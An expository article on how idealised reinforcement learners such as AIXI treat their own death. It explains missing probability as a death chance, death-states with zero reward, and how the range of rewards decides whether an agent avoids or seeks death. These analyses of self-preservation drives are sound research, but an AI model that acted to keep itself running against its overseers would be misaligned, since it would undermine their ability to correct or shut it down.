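# Death, survival and self-preservation in universal reinforcement learners

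## Universal reinforcement learners and why their probabilities fall short of one

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect numerical reward. A universal reinforcement learner is an idealised agent of this kind that can learn any environment in a very large class, such as all environments that a computer program could simulate. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI computes the expected reward of each course of action and takes the action with the highest value. Survival is not part of its definition, which raises the questions of how such an agent acts when it could die and whether it can know that it is mortal.

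The mathematics of AIXI makes this question precise, because the probabilities the agent assigns to everything it might perceive next can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question this interpretation. Understanding either position requires knowing how the agent works and where the shortfall comes from.

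### Actions, percepts and value

The agent and environment take turns. In each cycle t, the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

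The history h is the full record of actions and percepts up to the present cycle. A policy π is a rule that fixes the next action for every possible history. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept e for every history h and action a. These probabilities may depend on the whole past but not on future actions. The environment may also contain traps that the agent cannot leave once it has entered them. Much of practical reinforcement learning assumes that there are no such traps, but a theory of death can hardly make that assumption.

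The agent is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is computing the player. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy, because the environment can affect the agent only by sending percepts or failing to send them.

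Rewards that continue for ever can add up to infinity, so the theory gives them weights. The reward of cycle t counts with a discount weight γ_t, which is never negative, and the weights of all cycles together have a finite sum. The weight that remains from cycle t onward is

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) + …

The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γ_t = γ^t for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. Discounting also helps to ensure that an optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter describe an undiscounted example in which the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first cycle in which it presses a certain button. The agent should press the button at some point, but pressing it one cycle later always gives a larger reward, so no policy is optimal. With summable weights, bounded rewards and finitely many actions and percepts, every environment has an optimal policy.

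The value of a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from now on, divided by Γ_t. If the agent has just taken action a after history h and follows policy π from then on, its value in environment ν is

V(h, a) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ_e ν(e | h, a) × [γ_t × r(e) + Γ_(t+1) × V(h, a, e)]

The sum runs over all percepts e, and r(e) is the reward that e contains. For each percept, this recursive value function adds the immediate reward to the value of the situation that follows, and multiplies the total by the percept's probability. A reward counts as soon as the percept carrying it arrives, whatever happens afterwards.

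Dividing by Γ_t keeps values comparable over time. With γ = 0.9, the current cycle's reward has a relative weight of 0.1, the next 0.09, the one after that 0.081, and so on. An agent that is sure of reward 1 in every cycle therefore always has value 1. Without the division, its value would fall towards zero only because less discount weight remained.

### AIμ, AIξ and AIXI

The letter μ stands for the true environment. AIμ is the agent that knows μ from the start and follows the policy with the highest value in that environment. It has nothing to learn, so it is useful for studying an agent's motives separately from its beliefs.

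AIξ does not know the true environment. It has a countable class of candidate environments, gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w_ν, and plans with the mixture

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) × ν(e | h, a)

Here w_ν(h) is the posterior weight of ν, that is, its weight in the light of the history so far:

w_ν(h) = w_ν × ν(percepts in h | actions in h) / ξ(percepts in h | actions in h)

Under Bayes' rule, a candidate gains weight when it assigned the observed percepts a higher probability than the mixture did. Its weight drops permanently to zero if it assigned probability zero to percepts that then occurred.

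AIXI is the AIξ agent with one particular class and one particular prior. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only ever rise towards the true figure; the technical term is lower semicomputable. The prior weight is

w_ν = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of its shortest description. An environment with a description ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a universal method for predicting sequences on the same principle.

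AIXI learns any computable environment in the sense that its predictions about the results of the actions it takes become accurate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is optimal only on average: it does not earn the most reward in every environment, but no agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior. This optimality depends on the prior, and Leike proved that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically.

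*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI is also incomputable, whichever universal machine one uses to measure description length. The results about its death therefore concern an ideal agent, and Martin and colleagues warn that the computable agents people build may behave differently.

### Why some of the probability goes missing

An ordinary probability distribution over sequences, which mathematicians call a measure, obeys a simple accounting rule: the probability that a sequence begins with x equals the sum of the probabilities of all the ways in which x can continue by one symbol. A semimeasure obeys a weaker rule. For every finite string x,

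ν(x) ≥ Σ_a ν(xa)

where a runs over the possible next symbols, and the empty string has probability at most one. In terms of the next symbol, the conditional probabilities may add up to less than one. The missing amount is the semimeasure loss. For an environment the rule is the same, with percepts as the symbols and the agent's actions given.

Semimeasures arise from programs. Suppose a machine reads a stream of random bits, as if from a fair coin, and writes output symbols that it can never erase. Let ν(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. If the machine keeps writing forever, whatever bits it reads, ν is a measure. But a machine can also write a few symbols and then compute endlessly without writing another. The probability that it stops writing after x is included in ν(x) but not in the probability of any longer output. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes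 this probability as getting "lost".

Such programs can't be left out of the mixture because no algorithm can pick them out. This is a form of the halting problem: no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A program that has written nothing for a million steps may write on the next one, so no finite wait can show that it will stay silent. Wyeth and Hutter point out that approximating AIXI's mixture requires at least being able to list its members, and that one can list all probabilistic programs, but no procedure filters out those that fail to define a measure.

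Sterkenburg gives the argument behind this for functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all computable functions f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on that return an answer for every input. Define a new function by g(x) = f_x(x) + 1. This function is computable and always returns an answer, so it must be in the list, say as f_i. But g(i) is f_i(i) + 1, which is not f_i(i), so g cannot be f_i, and no such program can exist. If the list may also contain functions that return no answer for some inputs, the contradiction disappears, because f_i(i) may have no value, and then g(i) has none either. A complete list must therefore include some of these functions.

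The same construction shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. At each step, we compute the probabilities the predictor gives to 0 and 1 as the next symbol, then append a symbol whose probability is at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

One can still define mathematically a mixture that excludes the contributions of all programs with finite output. Leike and Hutter compared this mixture with Solomonoff's, which includes them, for sequence prediction. An ordinary computer can approximate the next-symbol probabilities of Solomonoff's mixture through successive estimates that converge to the right values, though nobody can tell when the estimates are close. No computer can do this for the mixture that excludes those contributions.

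Semimeasures are needed only if the universal mixture must be one that a machine could at least approximate. Sterkenburg points out that someone who drops every demand of computability can instead mix all computable measures, which gives proper probabilities and learns every computable sequence just as well. Sterkenburg therefore regards the semimeasure as primarily a formal necessity, adopted to obtain a class that contains its own universal element. This is a fair description of how the missing probability entered the theory, but it leaves open whether an agent built on the theory behaves as if the missing probability meant something.

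### A mixture of three programs

Three programs are enough to show the effect. Each writes a sequence of zeros and ones. The first copies fair coin flips forever. The second writes zeros forever. The third writes 00 and then nothing more. If their descriptions are one, two and two bits long, the rule 2^(−length) gives them prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Suppose the first two symbols are 00. The coin-flipping program gave this a probability of 1/4, and the other two gave it a probability of 1. The mixture's probability for 00 is therefore 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/8, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior weights below.

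| Program | Prior weight | Probability of 00 | Posterior weight after 00 | Next symbol 0 | Next symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Zeros for ever | 1/4 | 1 | 2/5 | 1 | 0 |
| 00, then silence | 1/4 | 1 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 1 | 5/8 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 |

The mixture assigns probability 1/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 = 1/2 to the next symbol being 0 and 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10 to it being 1. These add up to 3/5, and the missing 2/5 is the posterior weight of the program that writes no more symbols.

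In general, the shortfall of a mixture after any history is the average of its members' shortfalls, weighted by their posterior weights. It changes as the evidence changes. In the example, there is no shortfall for the first two symbols because every program writes at least two. AIXI's mixture contains infinitely many programs, and some of them stop after any given history, so a little of its probability is always missing.

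### Solomonoff normalisation

Solomonoff also described a way to restore the missing probability. One divides each next-symbol probability by the sum of all of them:

ν_norm(a | x) = ν(a | x) / Σ_b ν(b | x)

The probability of a whole string is then the product of these rescaled steps, starting from one for the empty string. For an environment the formula reads

μ_norm(e | h, a) = μ(e | h, a) / Σ_e′ μ(e′ | h, a)

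In the three-program mixture after 00, the divisor is 3/5. Dividing by it raises the probability of a 0 from 1/2 to 5/6 and that of a 1 from 1/10 to 1/6. They now sum to one, and a 0 is still five times as likely as a 1. Removing the silent program and rescaling the posterior weights of the other two to 1/3 and 2/3 gives the same probabilities. This fits Wyeth and Hutter's rough description of the method as ignoring, at each step, the hypotheses that make no prediction. The formula is undefined when the divisor is zero, which happens when the original environment is certain to send nothing.

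Because the divisor never exceeds one, rescaling cannot lower the probability at any step, so ν_norm(x) is at least as large as ν(x) for every string x. In the example, the probability of the string 000 rises from 5/16 to 5/8 × 5/6 = 25/48. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that, because of this inequality, the normalised version of Solomonoff's universal mixture predicts just as well as the original. But normalising weakens the mixture's computability. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* notes that the normalised mixture can still be approximated, but no longer by estimates that rise steadily from below.

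The choice between the two versions matters much more for an agent that acts. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise no percept arrives and the interaction ends. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to one, always taking action 1 has value 1. If the agent always takes action 2, it receives the reward of cycle t with probability (1/2)^t, so the value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. AIμ takes action 1 in every cycle.

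Normalising this environment raises the probability of receiving a reward of 2 after action 2 from one half to one. Always taking action 2 then yields a reward of 2 in every cycle, for ever, and has value 2. An agent that plans with the normalised probabilities therefore takes action 2 every time. In the original environment, such an agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of receiving its tenth reward.

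## Death as missing probability and as a state with zero reward

AIμ refuses the risky action in the perilous environment, but describing this as avoiding death requires a definition of death. Martin and colleagues give two. In the first, an agent dies when its environment stops sending it percepts. In the second, it dies when it enters a state that it can never leave and where it always receives the same percept. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward acts identically under both definitions, provided that the state's reward is zero.

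### When no percept arrives

The first definition uses the semimeasure loss. After history h and action a, the loss of an environment ν is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

An agent dies at time t if the true environment μ returns no percept after the action a_t. The probability of this is μ's loss at that point. If the agent does not know μ and plans with a mixture ξ, then ξ's loss is the agent's estimate of that probability.

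A missing percept ends the interaction permanently, because the agent cannot try another action. A policy assigns an action only to complete histories, which are the empty history at the start and every history that ends in a percept. A history that breaks off after the agent's own action is incomplete, so the policy specifies no next action and the environment has nothing to respond to. In the video game comparison, the player can press a button only after a new picture appears, so the game stops if no picture comes.

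Time in the model is just the count of cycles, so an agent that receives its next percept after a year has not died. The definition of death also doesn't refer to a body, machine or program that the agent could lose, whereas other work defines death as the loss of the agent's code.

Martin and colleagues point out that any sequence of death probabilities can be matched by infinitely many semimeasures. Suppose an agent should face a 10% chance of death in the first cycle, 20% in the second and none afterwards. An environment with only one possible percept can produce these risks by sending that percept with probability 0.9, then 0.8, then 1, so the agent survives the first two cycles with probability 0.72. Splitting the 0.9 between two percepts, in any proportion, gives other semimeasures with the same risk.

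### A state the agent cannot leave

The second definition makes death a kind of trap. In simpler models of reinforcement learning, a trap is one state in a list. Universal agents work with histories and have no such list, so Martin and colleagues define the death-state by what the agent perceives. They choose one percept, the death-percept e^d, consisting of an observation o^d and a reward r^d. The agent is in the death-state at time t if, from then on, it receives e^d with probability 1 in every cycle, whatever it does. It dies at time t if it is in the death-state at t but was not at t − 1.

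Formally, this agent goes on receiving percepts and choosing actions forever, but its actions no longer affect anything. The observation o^d doesn't matter, because no information could help the agent leave the death-state. The definition leaves the reward r^d open, although r^d affects whether the agent seeks death. An agent that receives r^d in every remaining cycle has value r^d, so a death-state with reward 0.9 would attract an agent that otherwise expects 0.5 per cycle.

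If we use both definitions, an agent could die in two different ways in an environment that has both a death-state and semimeasure loss. Martin and colleagues show that they can translate every failure to send a percept into an entry into a death-state, so they don't need to exclude environments whose probabilities sum to less than one.

### The equivalent death-state environment

For any environment μ, they construct a second environment μ′ by the following rules:

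- The percepts of μ′ are the percepts of μ and one new percept, e^d.
- The reward in e^d is 0.
- As long as e^d has not occurred, every ordinary percept has the same probability in μ′ as in μ.
- The probability of e^d is L(h, a), the probability that is missing from μ.
- Once e^d has occurred, it has probability 1 in every later cycle.

The probabilities in μ′ always sum to one, because e^d gets whatever probability the other percepts leave over. The agent therefore cannot die in μ′ by failing to receive a percept. In each cycle, its probability of entering the death-state equals the probability that μ would have produced no percept.

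The death-percept has to be new, because if it were already one of μ's percepts, an agent in μ might receive it and carry on as usual, which would contradict the last rule. The original policy has no action for histories that contain e^d, so it has to be extended to cover them. Any extension will do, because nothing the agent does in the death-state has an effect.

Solomonoff normalisation shares the missing probability among the percepts that the agent can receive only if it is alive, whereas μ′ assigns all of it to a percept that means the agent is dead.

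### Why the two values are equal

Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues states that every policy has the same value in μ and in μ′, after any history of ordinary percepts. The proof uses the recursive value function in an unrolled form. If one substitutes the formula for value into itself again and again, the factors Γ_(t+1), Γ_(t+2) and so on cancel, and the result is

V(h) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ_(k≥t) Σ_(e_t…e_k) γ_k × r_k × μ(e_t…e_k | h, a_t…a_k)

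The policy determines the actions. For each future cycle k, the formula multiplies the final reward r_k of every possible string of percepts through that cycle by the discount weight γ_k and the string's probability. Each reward therefore counts in proportion to the chance that the agent lives to receive it.

The first line of the proof is the formula for the value in μ′. It matches the formula for μ, except that μ′ replaces μ and the strings may contain e^d.

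The second line splits the inner sum into strings made up entirely of ordinary percepts and strings that end in e^d. The remaining strings, in which an ordinary percept follows e^d, have probability zero in μ′ because the agent never leaves the death-state.

The third line replaces μ′ with μ. This does not change the sum over ordinary strings, because the probability of a string is the product of its one-step probabilities, which are the same in both environments. The sum over strings that end in e^d is zero in both environments, because every term contains the factor r_k = 0.

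Only the ordinary strings remain in the fourth line, weighted by their probabilities in μ. The fourth line therefore equals the value in μ, which completes the proof.

The death reward enters the argument at only one point, and it is easy to see what would happen if it were not zero. For each cycle k, the strings that end in e^d would contribute γ_k × r^d multiplied by the probability that the agent is dead by then. Writing V′ for the value in μ′, this gives

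V′(h) = V(h) + r^d × D(h)

D(h) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ_(k≥t) γ_k × P(dead by cycle k)

D(h) is the expected share of the remaining discount weight that falls on time steps when the agent is dead. If the agent's policy carries no risk of death, D(h) is zero and the death state's reward, r^d, is irrelevant. If the policy carries a risk of death while some discount weight remains, D(h) is positive, and the two values are equal exactly when r^d = 0.

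### A running example

Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment illustrates these quantities if the reward for action 2 is replaced with a variable x. Action 1 still safely gives a reward of 1, and action 2 still ends the interaction with probability 1/2 before giving its reward. The discount weight of cycle t is 2^(−t), so the current cycle always has half of the remaining weight.

An agent that survives a cycle faces the same choice again, with the same relative weights. This makes the values easy to find. If v is the value of always choosing action 2, then

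v = 1/2 × (x/2 + v/2)

The 1/2 outside the brackets is the chance of surviving the cycle. The brackets contain the current reward and the value of continuing, each with half of the discount weight. The solution is v = x/3. For x = 2, this gives 2/3, as before, which is less than the safe policy's value of 1. For x = 4, the risky policy has a value of 4/3, so AIμ takes action 2 in every cycle, even though this gives it a 1/2 chance of dying before its first reward.

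The two policies break even at x = 3. If only the current cycle mattered, a reward of 2 would be enough, since half of 2 is 1. The further 1 compensates for the later rewards the agent would lose by dying, and this loss is its only reason to avoid death.

In the equivalent death-state environment, action 2 gives x with probability 1/2 and e^d with probability 1/2, after which e^d repeats forever. An agent that always chooses action 2 is dead by cycle k with probability 1 − 2^(−k), so D = 2/3 and the risky policy is worth x/3 + (2/3) × r^d. With x = 4 and a death reward of 0, this is 4/3, the same as in the original environment. A death reward of −1/2 lowers it to 1, which equals the value of the safe policy. A death reward of −1 lowers it to 2/3, so AIμ would choose the safe policy.

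### A reward that nobody specified

The theorem implies that an agent that plans with semimeasures acts as if death gave zero reward. Martin and colleagues observe that this zero is "nowhere explicitly represented". AIμ has no percept for death and no reward attached to it. The zero arises because expected value sums reward times probability over all percepts, and death, which has no percept, adds nothing to the sum. Whether zero is a bad outcome depends on the other rewards the agent could receive.

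They conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without an explicit representation of it, let alone one that its designers could read. This is plainly right in the running example. AIμ weighs the danger of action 2 correctly, although the only thing in its model of the environment that corresponds to dying is a pair of numbers that sum to 1/2.

Martin and colleagues also argue that the agreement between two such different definitions should increase confidence that they capture something general about death. The agreement is weaker support than it may appear, because a death-state can give any reward and the construction sets r^d to 0, the only value that produces the agreement. The theorem shows which death-state matches the end of the interaction, but it cannot show that a designer who wanted to model death should choose that reward. It also concerns only expected reward.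 An agent that valued percepts for another reason, such as the information in them, might well distinguish between receiving e^d for ever and receiving nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter describe the same result in terms of whole histories. If the missing probability is the probability that the interaction ends, some histories are finite, and the agent needs a utility for each of them. Entering a death-state with zero reward is equivalent to ending the interaction and crediting the agent with the discounted rewards it has received so far, with no further reward or penalty. Wyeth's informal blog post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* calls this valuation the natural one for a history that ends.

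### Reward earned before death

Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI did not define value in this way. It used what is now known as the iterative value function. For a fixed horizon m, the last cycle that the calculation includes, this function is

W_m(h) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ_(e_t…e_m) μ(e_t…e_m | h, a_t…a_m) × (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m)

and the iterative value W(h) is the limit of W_m(h) as m grows. Here a single probability, that of the whole string up to the horizon, multiplies all the rewards in the string. In the recursive function, each reward has as its weight the probability of reaching the cycle in which it arrives.

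In a safe environment the two functions agree, because the probability of a string up to cycle k equals the total probability of all its continuations up to cycle m. With semimeasure loss, the continuations have a lower total probability. The difference is the probability of histories in which the agent receives the reward at k and dies before m. The iterative function gives these histories no weight.

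In the running example with x = 4, an agent that always chooses action 2 survives m cycles with probability 2^(−m), and a history of that length has a discounted reward of 4 × (1 − 2^(−m)). The iterative value is the product of this probability and this reward.

| Horizon m | Always action 1, both functions | Always action 2, recursive | Always action 2, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
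| 2 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.313 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 1.332 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.333 | 0.004 |
| Limit | 1 | 4/3 | 0 |

As the horizon grows, the recursive value of the risky policy rises towards 4/3, while its iterative value falls to zero. The iterative value falls because the agent almost certainly dies eventually, and the iterative function then discards all the reward the agent earned.

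The iterative function sums only over histories that never end and keeps their small probability unchanged. Leike and Hutter write that it "conditions on surviving forever", but conditioning in the usual sense would also divide by the probability of survival. That would give the risky policy a value of 4, the same as in the normalised environment.

The iterative function also does not make an agent avoid every risk. Taking action 2 once and action 1 ever after has an iterative value of 1/2 × (2 + 1/2) = 5/4, which is higher than the value of never taking the risk. If the agent survives and recalculates, its past reward of 4 no longer counts, so one more gamble again has the higher value. An agent that recalculates in every cycle will therefore gamble in every cycle, which is the policy with an iterative value of zero. The recursive function cannot produce this conflict, because it calculates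 the value of an action from the values of the situations that follow.

Leike and Hutter illustrate the problem with the iterative value function using an environment with one choice. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Taking α yields more reward, but its iterative value is zero because no history that begins with α continues. The iterative value of β is positive, so an agent that maximises iterative value takes β however small ε is, and gives up nearly all of the available reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that such an agent does not maximise expected reward.

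The equivalence theorem also fails for the iterative value function. That function gives the risky policy a value of zero in μ but 4/3 in μ′, where no probability is missing and the recursive function gives 4/3 as well. Missing probability is therefore equivalent to a death reward of zero only under the recursive function, which Martin and colleagues use.

Leike and Hutter explain the iterative value function as the natural adaptation of a method for games such as chess. A chess program looks ahead to a fixed depth, scores the final positions and works backwards. For an environment that involves chance, an average replaces the opponent's best reply. This is harmless unless the sequence can end early. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt still defines value iteratively, and that if missing probability is read as death,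 the agent "only values trajectories for which it lives forever".

### What a computer could approximate

Leike and Hutter rejected the iterative function over computability, not because of any view about death. They hold that an ideal agent can guide practical research only if it is limit computable, meaning that a computer can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one. They speak informally of the environment "ending", but they say their proofs do not depend on this reading, and they decline to debate whether it is reasonable to expect an environment to end.

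Neither version of AIXI is limit computable by default, partly because it is hard to establish that two actions have exactly the same value. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best. This makes AIXI limit computable with the recursive value function but not with the iterative one. For some choices of the universal machine used to measure description length, even an approximately optimal agent with the iterative value function would have to solve problems that are not limit computable.

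The reason is the effect of a distant death. Suppose that action α gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 in each cycle, but the environment first runs a fixed program on the cycle's number and sends the percept only once the program halts. If the program never halts on some number, the percept never arrives and the interaction ends. Leike and Hutter's proof uses environments of this form, each of which Leike calls a "conditional heaven".

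Under the iterative function, β is worth 1 if the program stops on every number and 0 if it fails to stop on even one, however large. To choose well, the agent must settle infinitely many halting questions. Under the recursive function, a late failure reduces β's value only slightly. With the discount weights of the running example, β is worth 1 − 2^(−n) if the program stops on the first n numbers and fails on the next, so β is better than α whenever n is at least 2. The agent therefore needs to know only whether the program stops on each of the first two numbers. A computer can eventually answer both questions correctly by assuming that the program does not stop and changing the answer if it does.

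If the agent's lifetime is fixed at a finite number of cycles, this advantage disappears, and an approximately optimal agent is limit computable with either function. The iterative agent still loses credit for the reward it earned before an early death.

Leike and Hutter's proof for the recursive function assumes that no reward is negative. Looking one cycle further ahead can then never lower the total, whereas in the table the iterative value of the risky policy shrinks as the horizon grows. Wyeth and Hutter add that if rewards can be negative, a computer cannot in general approximate the recursive value from below.

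## How the reward range decides whether an agent avoids or seeks death

An agent that plans with missing probability acts as if death gave a reward of zero, so it avoids or seeks death depending on whether its other rewards are above or below zero. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, avoids certain, immediate death if no reward is negative and chooses it if every reward is negative. Subtracting a constant from all rewards can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a death-seeking one, although this has no effect in a safe environment.

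### Certain and immediate death

Suppose that after history h some action a′ leads to certain death, so that L(h, a′) = 1. This action has value zero, whatever the rewards are and whatever policy the agent would have followed afterwards (Martin and colleagues, Lemma 6). When the loss is 1, every percept has probability zero, so every term in the recursive value function is zero.

Theorem 7 covers bounded rewards that are never negative, and assumes that at least one action has a nonzero value. Because the rewards are never negative, that value must be positive. It therefore exceeds the value of a′, which is zero, so AIμ does not take a′.

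In Theorem 8, all rewards are bounded and negative. An action that does not lead to certain death has some chance of bringing a percept with a negative reward, and later rewards cannot offset it because they are negative too, so the action's value is below zero. The fatal action has a value of exactly zero, so AIμ takes it, and Martin and colleagues call this agent suicidal.

Both theorems apply only when death is certain and immediate. If death is certain but delayed, an agent with positive rewards may choose it. With the discount weights of the running example, an action that gives a reward of 3 now and ends the interaction in the next cycle has a value of 3/2, which is more than the value of a safe reward of 1 in every cycle. If the signs are reversed, the agent prefers a reward of −1 in every cycle forever to a reward of −3 now followed by death. AIXI never meets the certainty condition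 by its own estimate, because its mixture always contains some environments that would send another percept.

Martin and colleagues introduce the death-seeking result with rewards from −1 to 0, but their proof requires rewards strictly below zero. When 0 is included, death is never worse than the alternatives, but it is not always better. If a safe action gives a reward of 0 in every cycle, it has the same value as death, and the definition of AIμ does not specify which one the agent chooses. Theorem 7 avoids the same tie by assuming an action with non-zero value. Theorem 8 doesn't need this assumption because any action that might keep the agent alive has a negative value.

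### What a constant does to a policy's value

In a safe environment, adding a constant c to every reward adds c to the value of every policy, because the relative weights of all cycles sum to one. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every value by the same number. Neither change affects which policy is best, so the choice of reward range is normally a matter of convenience.

Missing probability changes the effect of adding a constant. With r_k + c in place of r_k, the unrolled value function becomes

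V_c(h) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ_(k≥t) Σ_(e_t…e_k) γ_k × (r_k + c) × μ(e_t…e_k | h, a_t…a_k)

The terms with r_k add up to the old value. In the terms with c, the inner sum runs over all percept strings through cycle k, and their total probability is the chance that the agent is still alive in that cycle. This gives

V_c(h) = V(h) + c × S(h)

S(h) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ_(k≥t) γ_k × P(alive in cycle k)

S(h) is the agent's expected discounted time alive, as a share of the remaining discount weight. It equals 1 − D(h), where D(h) is the share that falls on cycles when the agent is dead. The agent receives the constant c for each unit of discounted time it stays alive, which is a gain if c is positive and a loss if c is negative.

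Because S(h) = 1 − D(h), the new value equals c + V(h) − c × D(h). The first c is the same for every policy, so adding c to the rewards gives the same ranking of policies as keeping the rewards unchanged and giving death a reward of −c.

Unlike the two theorems, this rule covers probable and distant death. It also holds for AIξ, with the mixture's estimates in place of the true probabilities. If a risky policy has the higher value and a safe one the longer expected lifetime, the preference switches when c passes

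(V_risky − V_safe) / (S_safe − S_risky)

If two policies have different discounted expected lifetimes S, a large enough c makes the agent prefer the one with the larger S, however much reward it gives up. Because S is discounted, that policy may have a lower chance of living for ever. With the running example's weights, a policy that leads to certain death after ten cycles has S = 0.999, while a policy with a 1% risk of death in the first cycle and none afterwards has S = 0.99. With a large enough c, the agent would choose the first policy, although the second gives it a 99% chance of living for ever.

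Multiplying rewards by a positive number still doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because death's value stays at zero. But if a designer doubles all rewards before adding a constant, the constant must be twice as large to produce the same change in behaviour.

Martin and colleagues call the effect of the shift very unusual, but it does not contradict the principle that the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. That principle applies when all outcomes shift together, whereas here the implicit zero for death stays fixed while every other reward shifts. Their paper opens with David Hume's remark that misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation". For AIμ, a negative value likewise means that living is worse than death.

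### Shifting the rewards in the running example

In the running example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and never ends the interaction, while action 2 gives a reward of x with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the interaction. S is 1 for the policy that always chooses action 1 and 1/3 for the policy that always chooses action 2. Shifting the rewards by c gives these policies values of 1 + c and (x + c)/3, respectively.

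| Constant c | Always action 1 | Always action 2, x = 4 | Choice if x = 4 | Always action 2, x = 1 | Choice if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 2/3 | Risky | −1/3 | Risky |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | Risky | 0 | Tie |
| 0 | 1 | 4/3 | Risky | 1/3 | Safe |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | Tie | 1/2 | Safe |
| 1 | 2 | 5/3 | Safe | 2/3 | Safe |

With x = 4, AIμ takes the risk unless c exceeds 1/2. This agrees with the earlier calculation, where a death reward of −1/2 made the two policies equal.

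When x = 1, both actions give the same reward, so they differ only in the risk of death. With the original rewards, the safe policy has a value of 1 and the risky policy 1/3, so AIμ avoids the risk. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the reward for both actions −1. The safe policy then has a value of −1 and the risky policy −1/3, so AIμ takes the risk in every cycle, because an early death reduces the total negative reward. If another action led to certain death, AIμ would choose it instead, since its value would be zero.

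### Rewards of mixed sign

When some rewards are positive and others negative, neither theorem applies, but Lemma 6 still does. AIμ stays alive if the value of its best alternative to death is positive, and chooses certain, immediate death if that value is negative. In the table, x = 4 and c = −2 give rewards of −1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. Even if a fatal action were available, AIμ would choose action 2 despite the danger, because its value of 2/3 is greater than zero.

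Whether an agent seeks death also depends on its discount weights. Suppose an agent can either die now or receive −1 for n cycles and 1 in every cycle after that. Under geometric discounting, the bad period has 1 − γ^n of the total weight and the good period has the remaining γ^n, so staying alive is worth 2γ^n − 1. With γ = 0.9, this is positive for a bad period of up to six cycles. With γ = 0.99, it is positive for up to 68. If the bad period is any longer, AIμ chooses death, even though the good cycles that follow would never end.

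### Writing the death reward in

A designer can remove the dependence on the reward range by modelling death as a death-state with its own reward and shifting that reward along with the others. The agent then receives a reward in every cycle, alive or dead, so adding c to every reward adds c × (S + D) = c to the value of every policy.

In the earlier case x = 1, subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the death reward from 0 to −2. The safe policy is then worth −1. The risky policy is worth −5/3, with −1/3 from the cycles when the agent is alive and 2/3 × (−2) = −4/3 from those when it is dead. The safe policy is still better by 2/3.

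This remedy forces the designer to decide how bad death is compared with the agent's other possible outcomes. A designer who leaves death out of the model still makes that decision by choosing the reward range, perhaps without noticing. The reversal also disappears if missing probability represents ignorance about the next percept, as Wyeth and Hutter propose. Martin and colleagues suggest using the reversal as a safety device.

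### Reward sign and episode length in trained agents

A common type of practical reinforcement learning algorithm also implicitly assigns zero value to everything after an episode ends. Researchers usually divide training into episodes, which end when, for example, a robot falls over or completes its task. The algorithm estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, but at the last step of an episode it counts only the immediate reward. *ReBound* (2026) sets out this rule for a driving agent whose episodes end at a collision. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the zero as standard practice and warns that it makes agents undervalue endings when rewards are positive and overvalue them when rewards are negative.

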